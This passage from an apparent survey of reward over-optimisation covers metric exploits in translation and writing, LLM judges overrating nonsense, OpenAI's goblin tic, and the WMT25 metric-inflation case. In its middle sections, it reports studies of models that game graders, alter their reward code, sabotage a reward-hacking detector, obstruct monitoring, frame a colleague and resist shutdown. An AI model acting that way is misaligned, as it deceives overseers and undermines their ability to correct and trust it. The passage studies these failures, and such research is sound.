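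They measured the distance from the starting model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For the best of $n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. The gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. With invented values of 1 and 0.2, the gold reward for the best of $n$ would peak at a distance of 2.5, equivalent to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and return to its starting level at a distance of 5. The proxy's score would keep rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

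Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more. The six-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for the same improvement, so a safe KL divergence for one method is a poor guide to a safe one for the other.

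Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like ending the run early. It made the policy stop sooner but did not raise the gold reward at a given KL distance from the initial policy. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, a problem known as extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra words stop helping. Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors quality never falls as the score rises.

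The gold reward comes from a model, so these curves show what happens when one network imitates another. They don't reflect the errors human raters make, such as choosing an answer that only appears to meet the request.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, so over-optimisation does not require an explicit score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

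Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data changes the limit. In their theory, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its start. The gain in true reward is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

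where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The part with $K$ explains why the gain first grows with the square root of the divergence. Choosing the best of 100 by true reward, for instance, gains 2.5 standard deviations, and the bound for that divergence is 2.7. The part with $M$ reflects the fact that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, so the data cannot lead the policy to anything better than the best of those.

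Once the amount of comparison data is the limiting factor, the benefit of adding more grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold reward grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as predicted, and the curve explained 95% to 99% of its variation. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. The experiment selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

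### When a KL penalty fails

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy where the metric is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can fail if the metric's errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, even though their text is no better than the starting model's.

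Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, as in the table above, and a policy behaves exactly like the starting model on 999 of every 1,000 prompts. On the remaining prompt, it writes one of the rare texts that score above 10,000. Its average score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02 because so few outputs change. With normal errors, a rise of 10 requires a divergence of at least 25, roughly the same as choosing the best of 200 billion texts. The penalty for a large gain is therefore large when errors are normal and almost zero when they are heavy-tailed.

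Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

The theorem shows that the bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A policy learns only from texts it samples, and the starting model would write one of those extreme-scoring texts about twice in ten trillion attempts. To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with one of them. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous case with random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one for 1% of outputs would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and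 raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

Most metrics used in translation and essay training have a fixed maximum, which rules out this failure in its strict form, but they can still fail because their errors may depend on the quality or kind of text. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence caused the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. In their example, the metric is exact for very good and very bad texts but noisy for middling ones, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling texts with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the quality of the selected text tends to 0, but the usual normal-tail calculation gives 1, the top of the middling range. In either case, further selection stops producing better text.

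### Texts that exploited a flaw

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* trained an English-to-German translation model with minimum risk training on BLEURT. The trained model translated many unrelated sentences as the same hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff and contains a German word that does not exist. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, the model produced one version of the review 689 times and a near-copy 386 times, together more than a third of its output.

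BLEURT compares an output with a reference but does not use the source. It gave the hotel review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine. During training, the average BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. Training on BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, produced a policy that repeatedly output "Mallorca!".

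The likely causes differ by metric. For BLEURT, the translation data contained many hotel reviews, so the policy could easily produce such sentences, and BLEURT's own training data probably came from related collections. BARTScore tends to give high scores to text that a model can generate easily, including repetition. The collapse also depended on the translation direction. BLEURT agreed with the other metrics for translation into English but diverged from them for translation out of it, so a developer who had tested it only on English output would not have seen the problem. Training on COMET produced no universal translations in these experiments, but it lowered BLEU by 15% from English into German.

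A less obvious failure occurred in subtitle translation. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score GPT-4o's translations of Chinese video subtitles above those of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, which it did 99.5% of the time. They then trained the Qwen model with GRPO, using the reward model's scores as the reward. In one example, the speaker says that something is "not bad" and that the flexibility is still OK. The translation includes this but adds "It's ok! It's great!", which is not in the source, and the reward model still scored it favourably.

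The reward kept climbing and the translations stayed a normal length, but GPT-4o's scores did not rise with the reward, and the final model did worse than one that had received SFT on the same source texts. The reward model's near-perfect accuracy was misleading because it had learned to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of the untrained Qwen model, which it could do using almost any consistent difference in style. Once training changed the Qwen model's style, the reward model was scoring translations unlike any in its training data. The comparison with SFT is weaker because GPT-4o both wrote the SFT targets and served as a judge, but invented sentences are a fault by any standard.

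*ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) aims to generate artificial biology abstracts that researchers can share without exposing private data. Each prompt specified eight properties, such as the field, the organism and the experimental approach. A language model identified the same eight properties in the generated abstract, and the reward was the share that matched the prompt. PPO raised this share, but the policy learned to write a single sentence instead of a full abstract. Real abstracts average about 300 tokens. One generated sentence matched all eight properties but reported only that the researchers tested whether a kind of memory formation preserves synaptic plasticity in fruit fly larvae.

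No item in the rubric asked for an abstract, so leaving out the methods and results did not lower the policy's score. Some items were easy to satisfy by saying very little, such as one requiring that the text mention no specific disease. Another item required that the study rely on replicates of cells or animals. The scoring model presumably inferred this from the subject, because the sentence never states it. MAUVE, a separate measure that compares a whole collection of texts with real ones, fell sharply and revealed the problem.

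These texts look different, but each has a flaw that the scorer did not penalise enough. BLEURT did not detect that the review was unrelated to the source, the subtitle model gave too small a penalty for additions, and the rubric had no item for completeness. The universal translations are easy to spot by reading a few outputs. A short remark added to otherwise correct subtitles is much harder to notice, and someone who reads only the English will probably miss it.

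### Judges that overrate literary nonsense

LLM judges are harder to fool with hotel reviews, but they have weaknesses in matters of taste. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star, describes tests by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked GPT models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10, and repeated the tests many times with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

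The models consistently rated nonsense above plain prose, even with reasoning switched on. One of the most extreme of the highly rated phrases began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Adding nonsense to an argument also sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the models' rating of it.

AFP quotes no reply from OpenAI. Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and he later noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this to mean that someone at OpenAI had seen the work and adjusted the model. That is possible, but the model could also have picked up the phrases from online discussion of the experiment. Even if OpenAI trained the model to recognise those phrases, it might still overrate similar ones.

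Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who was not involved, told AFP that people might not be so different, but AFP reports no human ratings of Heilig's sentences. An earlier paper, *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), compared how people and language models rated grand-sounding but empty statements on a scale with a midpoint of 3. People gave them 2.56 on average and the models 3.70. GPT-4's ratings fell to about the human level when the prompt included worked examples, so the bias depended partly on the prompt.

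Other results show that LLM judges' scores depend on more than fancy words. *What is Good?* (2026) weakened different features of literary passages, such as vocabulary, rhythm and voice, and found that two models' ratings depended much more on structure and voice than on vocabulary. *SAGE* (2026) had a language model assess works in stages, and the model ranked canonical literature above pulp fiction and pulp fiction above stories by language models. This ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have been judging works by reputation: it gave almost the same scores from information about a text as from the content.

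These findings can be reconciled with Heilig's. A judge may rank ordinary writing sensibly and still fail on prose that people rarely write. Someone who uses it to compare two published stories may never notice this failure. But during training, a policy can drift towards whatever the judge overrates. If the judge overrates dense, portentous phrases, the policy would be rewarded for writing more of them.

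Heilig's tests show how the models behave as judges. Judges with this taste may also have supplied the rewards when developers trained the models, and so shaped the models' own prose, but this is conjecture. Heilig warned that such effects could pass from one version to the next as companies use models to assess each other's work. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) provides some evidence about the prose itself. It compared text from leading models with paraphrases of the same content and found that the models overuse rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses with the linking word left out, as in "the book the man read". All of these make text harder to read. The pattern was weaker in essays and differed between models.

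This fits the conjecture but does not test it, because human raters, the choice of training text or a developer's own taste could produce the same habits. POLARIS, the story writer trained on Gemini's scores, is a more relevant case. Human readers complained of its jargon-filled language, but they did not say whether the starting model wrote that way too. A direct test would train one copy of a model on scores from a judge that overrates nonsense and another copy on scores from a judge that does not, then have people compare the prose.

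### Does finer feedback reduce gaming?

Scoring parts of a text separately could help or hurt. It prevents a false sentence from being rewarded because other sentences are good. But every extra score is another proxy with its own errors, and a scorer may make more errors when it judges only a few words. Finer feedback also identifies exactly which words raise the score, so the policy learns faster, whether those words are good or merely overrated.

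Averaging several scores of the same quality helps more when their errors are less correlated. In the selection example, suppose a developer averages four scores, each with an error variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the average has an error variance of 0.25, and the text with the highest average out of 100 has a quality of 2.2, compared with 1.8 for a single score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the quality is 2.0. If all four scores make the same errors, it stays at 1.8. Four scores from one LLM judge, or four metrics trained on the same ratings, may make nearly the same errors.

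Experiments also give mixed evidence on whether finer feedback helps. In the Fine-Grained RLHF experiment on toxic language, sentence scores harmed fluency less than whole-text scores did, which suggests that finer feedback does less unintended harm. But in *ACTG-ARL*, the policy wrote one-sentence abstracts despite eight separate checks. The checks covered different parts of the subject matter, and none measured the quality the abstracts lacked. Rewarding medical keywords may likewise have encouraged contradictory X-ray reports, and the token-level method TOLE had to add noise to its rewards because the policy adapted to the classifier's quirks.

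*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* reports that training became more robust with "token-level constraints", which were a supervised loss on the reference translation's words and a combination of metrics. These constraints kept the policy close to human translations. Token-level rewards instead score each word the policy generates, so this result is not evidence for them.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of finer feedback on gaming. That would require using the same scorer at two levels of detail and having people check the text at several points as the reward rises. The comparison by Ramos and colleagues comes closest, since xCOMET supplied both the sentence scores and the word scores, but their translators rated only the finished models' output. If training stopped before over-optimisation began, the comparison cannot show which kind of feedback would have delayed it.

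## Do habits learned from a flawed score spread to other tasks?

Habits learned from a flawed score can spread to other tasks, though some spread further than others. The strongest evidence is for quirks of style, which can spread from the kind of text where the score favoured them to other kinds. Several experiments also show that a model trained to game some tests becomes more likely to game others. A few find that such training also leads to deception and sabotage, but those results vary between models and come mainly from programming tasks.

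### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the reward for one optional style, ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The personality's system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) asked the model to be a playful and wise mentor.

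After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%, which staff did not find alarming. Mentions of the creatures became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. It therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

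A playful prompt alone could explain some of this. To check whether training added to it, OpenAI compared texts the model wrote for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the texts with creature words. OpenAI does not say how much higher. Under a method such as GRPO, even a small difference in score can change a model's vocabulary if it is consistent enough.

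OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, mentions might triple from 4 to 12 per hundred responses with the prompt and from 5 to 15 per ten thousand without it. They would still be far more common with the prompt. But nearly all of ChatGPT's responses used other personalities, so those responses accounted for a third of goblin mentions despite their low rate.

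Reusing model-written text as training data probably strengthened the habit. Developers often use texts that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for SFT. If the reward made goblins more common in those texts, SFT makes the model mention them even more often, including in the next batch of texts. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, but that most mentions of frogs were relevant.

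OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction, which appeared twice according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, not to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant.

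OpenAI's explanation is convincing, but it relies on comparisons within past training runs. OpenAI does not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, and the published figures do not separate the spread caused by reinforcement learning from the spread caused by reused data.

### Why some habits stay with their prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced part of the goblin story under controlled conditions. They used SFT to teach small models to put the word "goblin" in their answers, always with the same system prompt, and then tested them with other prompts. They did the same for reward hacking in code, where a program passes the tests the model can see but fails the hidden ones. The table shows how often each habit appeared after training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

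| Habit | Model | With the training prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Goblins | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Reward hacking | Qwen3-4B | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Reward hacking | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 87.1% |

When the training prompt described a playful mentor, goblins appeared mostly with that prompt. Their rate was 62 percentage points higher with it than with other prompts. For reward hacking, the gap was only 18.5 points.

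Zhao and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. In their account, training with a bland prompt changes that default, while training with an unusual prompt mainly changes the model's behaviour under that prompt. Across 120 trained models, habits tended to stay more confined when the model's internal response to the training prompt was further from its response to the default prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

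Most of OpenAI's goblins stayed in the Nerdy setting, which had a very distinctive prompt. Some appeared elsewhere, which seems to conflict with this finding, but earlier training may have helped the habit spread. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit without a system prompt and then taught it again with a distinctive one, the gap between prompts shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. SFT data full of creatures could have prepared OpenAI's later models in the same way.

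If a developer trains a model to write stories using a judge that scores dense, portentous phrases highly, the developer has reason to check the model's emails and summaries too. The risk is probably greatest when the training prompts look like ordinary requests. Nobody yet knows how often such habits spread to other tasks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models.

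Training a model to write in a certain style can also change its other behavior. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes matter, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They also agreed with users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems.

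### Does gaming one test teach a model to game others?

A general tendency to look for whatever a grader will accept would matter more than a specific habit like repeating a word, because the tendency could show up in tasks unrelated to the training data.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *School of Reward Hacks*, which, unusually, included writing tasks. They collected more than a thousand short, harmless requests, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Each request states how the answer will be graded, and the example answer exploits a weakness in that method. If the grader counts keywords in an essay, the answer might be little more than a string of keywords. They trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models on these examples with SFT. As a control, they trained other copies on honest answers to the same requests, to separate the effect of learning to game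 the grader from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

The models trained on examples of gaming also gamed new kinds of tasks. Given a choice of graders, they tended to prefer the less knowledgeable one. Asked to write a reward function for themselves, they wrote one that gave them high marks. The training examples demonstrated the gaming openly, so the experiment shows only that the tendency can spread once a model has it. A model trained on a flawed writing metric would first have to find the exploit by chance, and the experiment does not show whether it would learn to game that metric.

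Results differ between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems that can be exploited in 26 ways. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used the remaining ones more often whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reward-seeking directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then measured how much the copies' behaviour differed. A model that ignores the grader should behave the same way in both cases. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 86 for a version trained to cheat on tests.

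The same method found the tendency in a model that nobody had deliberately taught to cheat. Højmark and colleagues examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning on capabilities can therefore make a model more sensitive to information about what the grader rewards, at least on tasks like these.

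### Does it lead to wider misconduct?

The evidence that learning to game tests leads models to harm people is less consistent. In an early experiment in 2024, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with mild cases, and then gave it the chance to alter the program that calculated its reward. The model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never tried in 100,000.

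Some of the models in *School of Reward Hacks* also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading. GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to avoid being shut down, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. The effect did not appear in every model, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also notes in its summary of the work.

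The best-known study of this question is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. The team told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on the tests that check its code, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to its training data. One of these cheats ends the program before the tests run, so that it appears to have passed. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using only programming tasks from Anthropic's real training in which cheating was possible.

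After the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on other tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to work on the study's own code, in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

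Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly because Anthropic has not released the model or the environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and programming-contest problems. Their models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the misconduct that followed was inconsistent. The table shows the four runs that learned to cheat from invented documents alone. In the monitoring test, the model can obstruct a system that would detect misbehaviour. In the colleague test, it can fabricate evidence against a human trader to gain more influence for itself.

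| Model and run | All tests | Obstructs monitoring | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 3 7B, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 3 32B, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 3 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the increase comes from one scenario, and two runs of the same model can differ by 26 points on it. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models the same way, but with the loopholes closed. The 32-billion-parameter model misbehaved significantly more than its control. The difference was less clear for the smaller model because its control had also begun to misbehave more. GPT-OSS-120B never learned to cheat from documents alone, and when it learned from hints in the prompt, its misconduct barely increased.

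A second replication found a stronger effect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution could not pass. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat, so reinforcement learning in general is an unlikely cause.

Their results also suggest that misconduct depends on how the model interprets cheating. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but on other tasks it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in their models. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 invented documents. The model described reward hacking favorably, but after learning to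 cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character.

### From code to prose

Language models are trained on plenty of text that describes ending a test early as cheating. Most flaws in writing metrics are less blatant. A policy rewarded for longer answers or more jargon drifts towards them gradually, usually without access to the scoring rule, and nothing in its training needs to mark the result as dishonest. A habit such as mentioning goblins in metaphors has no association with cheating at all. If misconduct spreads because the model associates its own behaviour with cheating, this gradual drift should be much less dangerous than the exploits in the coding studies.

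That argument is weaker when the prompt states the scoring rule, as in *School of Reward Hacks*. Even training on essays comes closer to that setup if the prompt includes the rubric and the model is rewarded for answers that meet the rubric's wording but not its purpose.

Some evidence also suggests that models represent cheating in code and in prose in overlapping ways. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) found patterns in a Qwen model's internal activity that accompanied cheating on programming tasks. Suppressing those patterns also reduced reward hacking in natural-language tasks. This makes it more plausible that cheating learned in one kind of task would spread to the other, but the experiment changed the model's behaviour while it was running and did not test whether training it to cheat at writing would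 make it cheat at code.

None of these teams used reinforcement learning on a flawed writing score and then tested the model for deception or sabotage. The goblin mentions in OpenAI's models came from a real reward for style, but OpenAI's account covers only how those words spread.

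## How can developers detect and limit over-optimisation?

At WMT25, the 2025 round of an annual machine-translation contest, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it below the best systems in most of the pairs they judged. Its developers had trained it on metrics closely related to those used in the automatic ranking, which probably inflated its lead. Developers can detect this kind of inflation by using metrics that have little in common with the reward, and confirm it with human readers. They can also limit over-optimisation during training, but most known remedies only delay it or block one particular way of exploiting the reward.

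### An automatic winner and its human ratings

Shy-hunyuan-MT comes from the Chinese company Tencent and has seven billion parameters. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe training it with SFT and then GRPO. The reward was

$$r = 0.2\,\text{BLEU} + 0.4\,\text{XCOMET} + 0.4\,\text{DeepSeek},$$

where the last term is a score from DeepSeek-V3 acting as an LLM judge. They then used the same reward to train a second model, which picks one of five candidate translations or writes a new one based on them. The final translation therefore came out of two rounds of optimisation for the same score.

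The contest's organisers first published their automatic ranking, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). For most language pairs, it combined five scores, four of which were related to scores in Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward. GEMBA, in the table, is a standard prompt for LLM judges.

| Score in the ranking | Relative in the reward |
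|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of the same metric |
| CometKiwi-XL | XCOMET-XXL, from the same family |
| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | GEMBA with DeepSeek-V3 |
| GEMBA with Command A | GEMBA with DeepSeek-V3 |
| MetricX-24 | None, though it also learned to predict human ratings |

The organisers rescaled each score, because the five have different ranges. If $x_s$ is the average score of system $s$ on one metric, the rescaled value is

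$$z_s = \frac{x_s - \text{median}}{\text{maximum} - \text{25th percentile}}.$$

If the best system scores 90, the median is 80 and the 25th percentile is 70, the best system gets a rescaled value of 0.5 and a system that scores 85 gets 0.25. The organisers averaged these values with equal weights, then rescaled the averages so that the best system received 1 and the worst received the total number of systems. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, for which nobody has shown learned metrics to be reliable, they used only the overlap metric chrF++. Shy-hunyuan-MT won every language except Bhojpuri.

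*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later reported the human ratings. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the results, with the human translation counted as an entry. A range of places means that the differences between the entries in that range were not statistically significant.

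| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine translation | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Ukrainian | 88.4 | 90.3 | 4–5 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |
| Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 94.9 | 19 |

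Shy-hunyuan-MT was in the top group for only three of the 16 pairs (English to Italian, English to Korean and Czech to Ukrainian), while Gemini 2.5 Pro was in it for 14. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the metrics in Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward may explain the discrepancy. Other systems also ranked lower when people rated them, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations.

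Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best system in the constrained category, which is for openly released models with at most 20 billion parameters, and it was in that category's winning group for 10 language pairs. A researcher who re-annotated 40 of the English-Serbian documents found errors in 7.0% of the system's words, compared with 5.8% for Gemini and 7.8% for the human translation. The contest doesn't show whether reinforcement learning helped or hurt, because human raters did not evaluate the version of the model from before that stage.

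An automatic ranking can fail badly, as it did for translation into Egyptian Arabic. The top four systems all scored below 4 out of 100 with human raters, while GPT-4.1, which the metrics ranked well behind them, scored 77. The likely cause is that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. CometKiwi's input does not specify the target language. The GEMBA prompt does, but the two judges still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 and 76 out of 100.

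The organisers had warned that the automatic ranking was preliminary and could favour systems tuned on metrics. But The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* reported that Tencent's models had ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs. Zheng and colleagues claimed first place in all 31, although their own table gives a rank of 11.5 for Bhojpuri.

### Why related metrics give false comfort

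To detect over-optimisation, developers usually evaluate with a held-out metric, one that was not part of the reward. In 2025, Pombal and colleagues coined the term "metric interference" for using the same metric, or related ones, for both tuning and evaluation. They found that it distorts scores even when the evaluation metric was not the one being optimised.

Related metrics make similar errors. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the best-scoring of 100 texts scored 3.5, of which about 1.8 was quality and 1.8 was error. Suppose a developer checks that text with a second metric whose errors are just as large. If the two metrics' errors are independent, the second metric gives the text about 1.8 on average, which is its true quality. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second metric's error on this text averages 80% of the first's, so it gives the text about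 3.2 on average. The developer would wrongly conclude that nearly all of the gain was real.

The English-Czech results from WMT25 show a similar pattern. MetricX scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| System | XCOMET-XL | CometKiwi-XL | MetricX-24 | Command A judge | GPT-4.1 judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 0.633 | −6.2 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
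| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 0.658 | −5.5 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Claude 4 | 0.522 | 0.606 | −7.9 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 79.6 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 0.643 | −6.5 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, and Laniqo, another contest entry, above Claude. The human raters disagreed on both. MetricX comes from a different developer and was not in Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward, but its scores had the same two errors as those of the COMET metrics. The LLM judges ordered these four systems correctly, even though Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained on another judge's scores. They were less reliable elsewhere, as both scored GPT-4.1's Czech translations slightly above Shy-hunyuan-MT's, while people rated GPT-4.1's six points lower.

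A held-out metric is most useful if it works differently from the reward. For a policy trained on a COMET metric, that could be an LLM judge, chrF, which measures how many character sequences a translation shares with a reference, or a program that checks names and numbers. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on a later generation of its translation models, compares metrics with human ratings from WMT26. The best LLM judges had an average correlation of about 0.83 with the ratings, compared with 0.75 for chrF and 0.68 for xCOMET-XXL. Systems tuned on xCOMET may have lowered its correlation. But chrF may have benefited because the WMT26 references were machine translations that people had edited or software had selected (WMT (2026)), and other machine translations are likely to share their wording.

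*Hy-MT3* also shows how hard it can be to interpret two metrics that give different results. Tencent's main metric is TransRubric, a rubric for LLM judges that it developed partly to guide its own work. Tencent's 30-billion-parameter model scored 94.1 on TransRubric for translation between Chinese and 32 other languages, compared with 90.4 for its predecessor. The score on GEMBA, which used a different judge model, rose only from 90.4 to 90.7. TransRubric may be better at detecting the remaining errors, or Tencent's development choices may have suited its own metric. Blind human ratings of the two models' translations would help settle the question.

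The choice of judge model matters too. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is one of TransRubric's two judges. When tested as a translator with reasoning switched on, it had the highest average TransRubric score, almost two points ahead of the next system, but came fourth on GEMBA.

### Human ratings and word audits

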